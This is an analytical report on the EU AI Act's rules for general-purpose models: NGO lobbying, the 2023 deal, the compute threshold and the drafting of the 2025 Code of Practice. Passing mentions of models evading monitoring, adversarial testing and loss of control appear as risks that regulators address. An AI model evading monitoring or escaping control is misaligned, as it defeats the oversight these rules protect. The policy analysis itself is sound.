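The rights groups' largest joint action came on the third day of the final trilogue. In *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), published by Amnesty International, 70 civil society groups and 34 individuals told the Council, the Commission and Parliament not to "trade away our rights". They opposed predictive policing, biometric systems that sort people by characteristics such as race or religion, and emotion recognition by police and border authorities. They also opposed mass biometric surveillance in public spaces, a blanket exemption for national security, and the export of systems banned in the EU.

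EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Amnesty signed the letter. No safety organisation prominent in the foundation-model dispute signed it. Two individual signatories came from organisations on Stanford's list of those seeking rules for foundation models: Paul Keller, policy director at Open Future, and Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal and chief adviser to the AI Now Institute. Some people and groups therefore took part in both disputes, although the letter covered only one.

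The letter of 8 December is strong evidence that rights groups gave priority to policing in the final hours, but weaker evidence about the previous month, because campaigners writing on the third day of talks concentrate on what they think they might still lose. Amnesty had criticised the three governments over foundation models in November. Hermes Center, an Italian digital-rights group that signed the letter, hosted the website of the Don't Spy EU campaign, which had opposed both self-regulation for these models and exemptions for police use of live biometric identification.

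Rights groups had good reasons for their choice. The signatories included organisations representing refugees, undocumented migrants, disabled people and sex workers, who could suffer directly from police surveillance or discriminatory predictions. Parliament also needed the groups' support more on policing, where the signatories described it as under pressure from the member states, than on foundation models, where the Commission and the Spanish presidency joined it in wanting some binding duties.

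The words "trade away" also point to a conflict between the two campaigns. In a trilogue, Parliament can give way on one issue to win on another. If its negotiators had accepted weaker limits on police AI in return for stricter duties on model developers, safety organisations would have gained while rights groups lost. The signatories did not accuse anyone of planning that exchange, but they had reason to fear it, and the two campaigns had not signed a common list of demands that would have ruled it out.

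## What did the December 2023 deal require, and did the campaign change it?

The deal of 9 December 2023 imposed binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, mostly to document the model, and required testing and risk reduction only for the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy failed to prevent binding rules, and Parliament failed to extend the stricter ones to more models. The public campaign of November probably had little effect on this result. The main features of the compromise had been proposed before the letters and statements appeared, and Parliament, Spain and the Commission were already defending binding rules.

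### Duties for every provider

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation, covering how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
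- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

A bank that wants to score loan applicants with a model can therefore expect the developer to explain what the model does well and badly, within the limits of trade secrecy. But Article 53 does not require the developer to find or fix biases before selling the model. The public sees only the training summary, because the rest of the documentation is confidential.

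Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if the provider publishes the model's parameters, its architecture and information on usage. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. If the bank chose an exempt model, it could examine the parameters but would have no right to an explanation of them, and parameters reveal little about the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, with the same exception for open-source models.

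The Act kept the idea of a code, which the three governments' non-paper had proposed instead of legal duties, but made it one way of meeting those duties. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, and allows civil society organisations to support the drafting. Until a European standard exists, a provider can rely on a code to show that it complies with the law. A provider that rejects the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. If no adequate code was ready by August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself.

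The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it could not use this power until 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a company with a turnover of €100 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond, according to a 2026 implementing regulation on EUR-Lex.

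### Models with systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can enter the stricter class. The model may have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers). The Commission may also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

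The Commission bases such a decision on criteria in Annex XIII, including the size of the model and its training data, and the number of people and businesses that use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. These measures of reach partly address AlgorithmWatch's complaint that the drafts classified models by their characteristics and ignored their effects on society. However, computing power triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities automatically, while a decision based on a model's reach requires the Commission to act.

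Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that high-impact capabilities are never enough on their own, because the Act defines systemic risk separately. On that reading, meeting the threshold would not settle whether a model poses systemic risk. The Commission has a textual reason to resist this reading, because under Article 51 a model with high-impact capabilities "shall be classified" as having systemic risk.

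The definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The risks must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law therefore contains the gap that BEUC had warned of in October. If a companion chatbot runs on a modest model, the model's developer has no duty under these articles to check whether it could manipulate users.

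Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it fail; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The evaluation must follow standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but the article does not require anyone outside the company to carry it out. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, allows for "internal or independent external testing".

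### Calculating the threshold

Engineers usually estimate the computing power used in training from the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is approximate. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

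| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% of the threshold |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 times the threshold |

These are roughly the figures for two models in Meta's Llama 3 family. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates slightly more computation for the larger one, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The amount of training data matters as well as size, so a developer could push the 70-billion-parameter model over the threshold by training it on about 24 trillion tokens.

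In a list that runs to about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models above the threshold and could not confidently rule out another 22. The 33 came from 12 developers, close to the ten or so providers that The Future Society had expected in its top class. The total is certainly higher now. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

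All these counts are uncertain because many developers do not publish how much computing power they use. Epoch AI often has to infer it from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when the group checked it against known cases. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10²⁵. If that were 2.2 times too high, the model would fall below the threshold. A provider can calculate the figure from its own records, so the uncertainty is a bigger problem for outsiders checking whether it should have notified the Commission.

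The threshold is also becoming outdated in two ways, one a reason to raise it and the other a reason to lower it. The reason to raise it is that developers keep spending more on training, so models that are no longer near the frontier cross it. The main projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is that the computing power of the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year. The Act describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a fixed threshold gradually covers models that no longer fit the description.

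Meanwhile, developers need less computing power over time to reach any given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold reduction each year. With a 3-fold reduction, an ability that first needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ a year later and 4 × 10²⁴ after two years, well below the threshold. With a 60-fold reduction, it would need 6 × 10²³ after one year. If that ability were dangerous, a regulator would want to lower the threshold.

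In December 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. The operation count includes reinforcement learning done after initial training, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

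The disclosure shows that computing power is a weak guide to models' relative capabilities. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, performed almost identically at predicting text after their initial training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the first and last took nearly the same computing power to train. The disclosure does not show that any leading model escapes the EU's stricter rules, because 10²⁶ is ten times the Act's threshold. Anthropic now proposes basing limits partly on what finished models can do and how well they can evade monitoring, with independent evaluators working inside the laboratories.

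The Act already allows for some of this. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. Bertuzzi reported that experts and governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version in force in late July 2026. Raising it and designating dangerous smaller models individually would address both problems, though the Commission would then have to test models it knows little about.

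### What survived from each side's text

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks | All models | None | Models with systemic risk |
| Test the model | All models, with independent experts | Possible item on the model card | Models with systemic risk; outside testers optional |
| Examine training data for bias | All models | Possible item on the model card | No duty to examine; providers document the methods they used |
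| Inform downstream providers | All models | Model card | All models except open-source ones without systemic risk |
| Disclose training content | Copyrighted material in generative models | None | Summary of all training content, for all models |
| Energy use | Reduce it | None | Document it |
| Cybersecurity | All models | Model card, with no minimum standard | Models with systemic risk |
| Report serious incidents | Not in Article 28b | None | Models with systemic risk |
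| Registration | All models, in an EU database | None | Providers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, and it publishes a list |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

For models below the threshold, the law is much closer to the non-paper than to Parliament's text. Developers have to describe the model but do not have to make it safer. The required documentation does go further than a model card, and developers can be fined for failing to provide it. For models above the threshold, the law kept most of Parliament's duties in some form and added incident reporting. The main requirement it dropped was the involvement of independent experts.

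The non-paper might have given the public more information on one point. Developers would have had to publish their model cards, whereas under the final law most documentation is shared only between companies and authorities.

The large companies' requests had mixed success. Microsoft had asked lawmakers to delete the references to independent experts, and the binding articles contain none. It had also wanted duties only for the most capable models, which it got for risk reduction but not for documentation. Google had asked negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, but they kept it. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but the final duty covers other training material too.

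### Reactions to the deal

BEUC called the deal "underwhelming" on the day it was announced. Besides the missing audits, it criticised the lack of public transparency about models and an "over-reliance on companies' goodwill to self-regulate". It also thought virtual assistants and AI-powered toys would be largely unregulated, because they do not count as high-risk. The criticism about self-regulation is fair for ordinary models, whose developers decide how much testing to do, but less fair for the most capable ones, whose developers have binding duties on risk, backed by fines. Consumer groups gained more from the rest of the Act than from its rules on models. BEUC welcomed the right to complain to an authority and the possibility of collective redress, both of which it had requested in October.

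The lobbying watchdogs were harsher. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the developers of the most advanced systems had "scored a major victory". It objected that negotiators had deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights. In a joint statement, it, LobbyControl and the Observatoire des Multinationales said the rules "largely exempted" general-purpose AI (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). The complaint about fundamental rights is accurate for models below the threshold. For those above it, the definition of systemic risk still mentions fundamental rights, so "largely exempted" is too strong.

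The group also wrote that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold. Epoch AI later estimated that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵, and Mistral Large, at 1.1 × 10²⁵, were also above it. Both models were available before the group published its investigation. The Mistral estimate is imprecise and only just above the threshold, but if it is right, Mistral, which had campaigned hardest against these rules, was among the first companies to fall into the strict class.

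Arthur Mensch of Mistral told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said that much work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory quoted both as evidence that lobbying had succeeded. Andrulis's reference to late improvements supports that reading. Mensch's remark also suggests that the companies had exaggerated the danger of binding rules, since the Act he called manageable included duties and fines that the three governments had tried to avoid. Mensch still warned against having to disclose business secrets.

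*A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) rounds up reactions to the deal but includes none from safety organisations. Judging by the groups' published demands, The Future Society came closest to getting what it wanted, with lighter duties for most models, stricter ones for the most capable, and computing power as the first measure. KIRA had asked for something similar. The Future of Life Institute got binding rules for the strongest models, but not the duties it wanted for all general-purpose systems or certification by an outside body before release.

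The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, also complained, telling Meyer that negotiators had sacrificed "future-proof AI legislation" for a quick deal. Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum expected the provisions for smaller companies to strengthen European start-ups. EDRi's reaction, as Meyer reported it, addressed facial recognition and exemptions for police and border authorities, but not models.

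### Did the campaign cause the result?

The dates make it less likely that the campaign had a large effect. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, had recovered some of his confidence in the law by 15 November, before the non-paper existed, and no safety organisation replied publicly until 21 November. By then, the Commission had circulated its compromise. The final law keeps that text's tiers, its initial reliance on computing power and its codes of practice.

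The final trilogue began at 3 pm on 6 December, and negotiators settled the rules for foundation models before suspending the meeting at 1 pm the next day, according to Agence Europe. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported that they reached provisional terms early on 7 December and then got stuck on law enforcement. The rights groups' letter of 8 December therefore came too late to affect the rules for models, which helps explain why it left them out.

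Parliament's refusal to drop the rules is the best explanation for why they stayed binding. The law could not pass without Parliament's consent, and its negotiators had resisted an exemption since the talks broke down, before the public campaign began. Agence Europe concluded after the deal that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Parliament did secure binding rules, but it kept much less of Article 28b's wide scope. This suggests that it used its veto to keep some duties and gave way on how many models they would cover.

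Spain helped by continuing to seek a compromise with binding duties. At the end of November, it refined its proposal for the 1 December meeting of member states' ambassadors, although France, Germany and Italy did not support its approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Spain wanted a deal before its presidency ended on 31 December. Its state secretary for AI, Carme Artigas, called the agreement a "historical achievement". Spain's efforts probably mattered most inside the Council, where the three governments needed one more ally to block a decision. It is not known which government might have joined them or what Spain offered to prevent it.

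The Commission's text explains the deal's structure better than its binding force. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?* expected Parliament to resist the compromise. But the three governments could defend it at home by citing the codes of practice and light duties for most models, and Parliament by citing the legal obligations. A leaked proposal from the final night also kept a tiered structure, according to a TechCrunch report reposted in AIPressRoom's *EU ‘final’ talks to fix AI rules to run into second day*.

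The European elections of June 2024 explain the timing of the deal. Belgium was about to take over the Council presidency, and Meyer thought that a delay into the new year could have left the law to "the chaos before looming European elections". But the deadline does not explain why the governments gave way and accepted binding duties, because it could also have pushed Parliament to accept codes of conduct to save the rest of the Act.

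The governments still had some leverage after the deal because their ambassadors had to approve the final wording. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* says the ambassadors considered reopening the negotiations before approving the text in February 2024. The threat of rejection may have discouraged anyone from tightening the text in those weeks.

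Later recollections also contain little credit for the campaign. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, quoted by cur.at, remembered "a huge push" by the three countries to exempt these systems completely, and a moment when it seemed the dispute might derail the whole law, but his quoted remarks do not explain what defeated the push. In the statements Meyer quoted, Benifei and Tudorache celebrated the law without mentioning outside support. Short statements on the day of a deal are weak evidence of what influenced anyone, but no published account by a negotiator is known to name a letter or poll that changed a government's position.

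The campaign may still have helped in ways that are hard to trace. Letters to Macron, Scholz and Meloni, and a poll showing majorities for mandatory safety checks, made it harder for the governments to present their position as the public's. Support from European academics and small businesses also gave Parliament's negotiators an answer to the charge that binding rules served only American companies. This could have strengthened their resolve in the final week, but the effect would be hard to distinguish from the resolve they had already shown in November.

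The groups more plausibly influenced the deal through their earlier work. Parliament could defend binding rules in December because it had adopted Article 28b in June, and consumer, rights and safety groups had been pressing its members for months before that vote. The release of ChatGPT would probably have forced Parliament to act anyway, but the groups had more opportunity to shape the duties in Article 28b before the vote than after it, when the three institutions were bargaining over an existing text.

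Nearly all the groups wanted independent checks on developers. Parliament's June text included them, but the binding articles agreed six months later did not. Article 55 did not rule such checks out, and it left the methods of evaluation to still unwritten codes of practice.

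## How much say did NGOs have in drafting the 2025 Code of Practice?

NGOs could comment on every draft of the Code of Practice, but the companies developing the models had more direct access to the people writing it. The companies also had more bargaining power, because the Code was voluntary and the Commission wanted them to sign it. NGOs still had a larger role than the AI Act guaranteed them, and a protest in the final week may have changed the text.

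### How the drafting worked

No EU law regulates how to draft a code of practice, which leaves much to the Commission's discretion, as Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) point out in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, an analysis for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The AI Act contains only a short provision on the process, reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The AI Office may invite model providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academics and downstream providers "may support the process". The Act therefore gave NGOs a lesser role than providers and did not oblige the AI Office to include either.

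On 30 July 2024, the European Commission invited all these groups to apply. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening online meeting on 30 September, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to turn the participants' comments into successive drafts. These experts led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical measures against those risks, and how companies govern them. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP.

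Participants could join any of the groups. Model providers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs in each round. The Commission had announced these workshops in its first invitation and promised to give all participants the minutes.

| Draft | Published | Working groups met | Provider workshops | Feedback forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | The following week | First held on 23 October, before the draft | About 354 |
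| Second | 19 December 2024 | Week of 13 January 2025 | Week of 20 January | About 229 general, 150 on risk assessment |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | Week of 24 March | About 158 general, 107 on risk assessment |

Providers met the chairs before the first draft was written. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) explains that the chairs based that draft on a public consultation and a provider workshop. NGOs could contribute to the consultation, which drew more than 430 responses, but they did not discuss the text with the chairs until after it was published.

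A researcher obtained the numbers of feedback forms through AsktheEU, a website for freedom-of-information requests to EU bodies. Between the second and third drafts, the number of each kind of form fell by about 30%. Participants may have run out of time or patience, or they may have had fewer objections.

### What the watchdogs found

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two lobbying watchdogs that had investigated Mistral and Aleph Alpha, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation of the drafting. It reported that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations but invited only about thirty to the provider workshops. Almost half of those invited were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Mistral was also invited.

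The other 350 or so organisations had to rely on working groups and large plenary meetings. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool where other participants could upvote them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Insiders told the watchdogs that the office sometimes avoided controversial questions. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, said there was no chat function and participants could only react to speakers with emojis.

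Some NGOs got to speak. In an announcement reposted in EOC's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the Commission promised speaking time to a "balanced set" of participants. However, the watchdogs found that the deadline to request a speaking slot could pass before participants had received the document they were to discuss.

In theory, voting on questions should have helped NGOs, because industry made up only about a fifth of the participants. Laura Caroli gave that estimate in *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an early 2025 commentary for CSIS, a Washington think tank. But she also divided civil society into three camps with different priorities: organisations worried about existential risk, consumer and human-rights groups, and copyright holders. A writers' association, for example, had little reason to vote for a question about biological weapons.

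NGOs also had trouble finding allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards.

The complaint about short deadlines is only partly convincing. Participants had 27 days, including Christmas, to comment on the second draft and 19 days to comment on the third. Both periods were longer than the two weeks the Commission had originally planned. But the third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning, and the working groups began discussing it six days later. Many NGOs had only one or two people following the whole process, who could not easily rearrange their work to review a long technical document at short notice.

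NGOs had long asked for their own workshop, but the chairs announced plans for one only with the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). By the end of March, providers had been through four rounds of workshops. Van der Geest recalled that when the NGOs' workshop took place, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible. This is the most serious of the watchdogs' findings, because advice has much less effect once the main choices have been made.

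The Commission's own announcements confirm the separate workshops and their timing, so the evidence for unequal access is strong. Some other complaints have weaker support. For example, the claim that participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the watchdogs. The later document request shows that the Commission had five sets of workshop minutes, but not which workshops they covered or whether participants had received them.

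Other accounts are more favourable to the Commission. Experts in the working groups told Torchio and Goodgeri that transparency declined only around the third draft, and the two concluded that the Commission had managed most of the process "skilfully". They thanked Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for contributing to their analysis, so they were not relying only on industry's view. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found civil society divided. Some groups complained of privileged access, while others praised the inclusive process but found it too fast and technical to follow easily.

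### The case for giving companies more access

The Commission denied favouring anyone. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said everyone had been able to take part on equal terms and "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's invitation, which offered providers an additional channel.

A better defence is that providers were deliberately given extra access because they would have to carry out the Code's measures and knew things about their models that the chairs needed to understand. The European Commission described them as the Code's main addressees when it reported on their first workshop. The distinction also followed the Act, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, reads as giving providers the leading role and everyone else a more limited, supportive one. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain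 told the watchdogs that the arrangement could count as a compromise, since the Commission had included civil society without having to.

Some companies thought they had too little influence. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society", although the AI Office had selected independent experts to lead them. Caroli also worried about the imbalance in numbers. She argued that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy and serve no purpose, because companies could choose not to use it.

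Google was right about the numbers, but participants did not vote on the text. The chairs decided which comments to accept, so a direct conversation with them could matter more than many written submissions. Caroli's argument is stronger, because a voluntary code needed companies' cooperation to work. That justifies consulting companies closely about what was feasible, but it does not explain why NGOs had to wait until the last round for a workshop.

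The chairs wrote in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". After the Code was finished, the European Commission (2025) defended it in a letter to the French Senate as a compromise shaped by more than a thousand participants. The Commission added that it had passed the Senate's criticisms to the experts before they completed the text.

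### The contractors

The watchdogs also objected to the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process. The Commission had hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders said the three organised meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised participants' written comments.

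All three had links to model providers:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, while the drafting was under way.
- Accenture, which sells AI services and works with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

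EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its work. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that these links should have disqualified the firms. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such links did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest and were not illegal, but might still be a political problem.

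The contractors' summaries of comments deserve the most attention, because the chairs had hundreds of forms to read in a few weeks and may have relied on them. A summary that left out an NGO's main point could have weakened its case without anyone noticing. Nobody has published evidence that this happened, and the best test would be to compare the forms with the summaries. The researcher who used AsktheEU requested both the forms and about eight of the contractors' reports and contract documents, and the Commission later sent him several batches of files.

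The two watchdogs said they would file a complaint on 4 June 2025 with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. They said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Kroet noted in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Ombudsman had already warned, in a 2020 case, about giving policy contracts to firms with a financial interest in the subject.

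The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries still open in 2026, none about the contractors. One concerned the Code, but it followed an MEP's complaint about possible gaps between the Code and the Act, including on energy reporting. The Ombudsman may have closed the contractor case, declined to open an inquiry or classified the complaint under another subject.

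### The threat not to sign

Companies had another advantage that equal access would not have removed, because they could refuse to sign the code. If a draft required outside experts to test every advanced model, a company that found this too strict could object and tell the chairs it might not sign, while an NGO that found it too weak could only object. The Commission might gain a signatory by weakening the requirement but could only lose one by strengthening it.

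Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that some in the EU had made large companies' signatures the "currency" of the Code's success, so companies could dilute it by threatening not to sign. They were not neutral observers, since Nemitz was a recently retired Commission director and Oueslati worked for The Future Society, which was taking part in the drafting. But others described the same pressure. A French Senate committee went further in its *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), accusing companies of "blackmailing" the Commission. An unnamed NGO representative told the watchdogs that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign, so the drafters had to offer them enough to get their signatures.

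A company that refused to sign the Code would still have had to comply with the Act in some other way, which could take more work. The Commission could write common rules as a fallback. It could also make the Code generally valid across the EU without the companies' signatures, a power Nemitz and Oueslati urged it not to underestimate.

The threat worked partly because the Commission seemed reluctant to use these alternatives. In February 2025, about a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code. Imposing rules on American companies that refused to sign would have meant a conflict with Washington as well as with the companies.

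The threat not to sign was probably most useful to companies that had not made up their minds. Meta's chief lobbyist said early on that the company would sign only if the Code changed significantly. Meta never signed, so any concession made to win it over failed. Google also cast doubt on its participation but later signed. By March 2026, 24 providers had signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is harder to show that the threat changed particular passages. In the third draft, the chairs softened several measures that companies had opposed, but they may have done so because they agreed with some of the companies' arguments about cost or feasibility. No published document records a chair giving up a measure in return for a signature.

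### Staying or leaving

NGOs could also threaten to withdraw, though they had less leverage. A walkout could embarrass the Commission, which wanted to present the drafting as inclusive. But the Commission could finish the Code without any particular NGO, and an organisation that left would lose its chance to comment.

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the negotiations on 2 April 2025. It complained of missing safeguards for the right to information and of the technology industry's "overwhelming influence in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft contained no concrete measure against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. "We have not been heard," he added, in Eunews' *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*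 (2025).

The organisation gave up little by leaving then, because the deadline for written comments on the third draft had passed three days earlier. Its departure attracted some political attention in May, when the French Senate committee expressed concern that participants were leaving and asked the Commission to bring everyone back to the talks.

Fortune (2025) reported that groups representing film producers, publishers, record companies and journalists said having no code would be better than the third draft. That position made sense for them because existing copyright law would still apply without a code. Groups worried about discrimination or dangerous capabilities had less existing law to rely on.

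Many of these groups stayed because they feared that leaving would weaken the text. One NGO representative told the watchdogs that staying allowed the Commission to "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum requirements might fall further without NGOs. Both fears were reasonable. For an organisation with one member of staff on the Code, leaving would have freed that person for other work but meant relying on others to defend its interests.

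Groups that stayed in the process could still protest in public. In late March, ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Writers' Council, Pour Demain and The Future Society were among the signatories of *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Virkkunen published by the Centre for Democracy and Technology. They credited the process with "many gains" but feared that the chairs were under great pressure to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign. They also cited a letter from the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act. These politicians were useful allies because they could say what they had meant the law to require, and because the Commission would still need Parliament's cooperation on other laws.

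BEUC did not sign the March letter, but it may still have taken part in the drafting, since an organisation could attend meetings and send comments without joining a public campaign. Caroli counted consumer groups among the civil society participants.

The last dispute over access came in July, after Nemitz and Oueslati had complained on 30 June that the Commission was meeting separately with a few leading American companies and showing only them the latest text. On 3 July, the Commission presented the main changes to all participants in an online meeting. One change removed the requirement for companies to publish information about how they managed systemic risks, because the organisers now believed the Act gave no legal basis for it.

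The next day, the European Writers' Council, Pour Demain, The Future Society and two other safety organisations, SaferAI and the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, asked for the requirement to be restored. They argued in the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025) that companies would already have prepared the documents for the AI Office, so publishing them would add little burden. The final Code, released on 10 July, required companies to publish summaries.

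The timing suggests that the protest helped, although others may have raised the same objection in private. It was at best a partial success, because the NGOs had asked for the wording of an earlier draft and got only summaries. It also depended on the NGOs having stayed in the process, because they learned of the deletion at a meeting for participants, with a week left to object.

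## Which risks must companies assess under the Code, and who won that dispute?

The Code requires companies with the most advanced models to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider discrimination, loss of privacy and other threats to fundamental rights, but they can set these aside after a first review. The risks that safety organisations stressed most stayed on the compulsory list from the first draft to the last. Discrimination, the main concern of rights groups, came off the list in March 2025, and the groups had reversed only part of that change when the Code came out on 10 July.

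### From six risks to four

The AI Act defines systemic risk in general terms, so the Code's drafters had to decide which dangers a company must look for. In the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, they named six: cyber attacks, weapons, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Companies could add others, such as mass privacy violations. The drafters had not yet decided what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and asked participants for advice.

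Some participants thought this list had its priorities wrong. The digital-rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology, or CDT (2024), complained that the list put discrimination last and described it narrowly, despite plenty of research on bias in existing models. CDT called the prioritization "backwards" because speculative risks ranked above harms that were already happening. Hugging Face, which runs a leading platform for sharing AI models and datasets, similarly argued in *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* that remote risks were over-represented.

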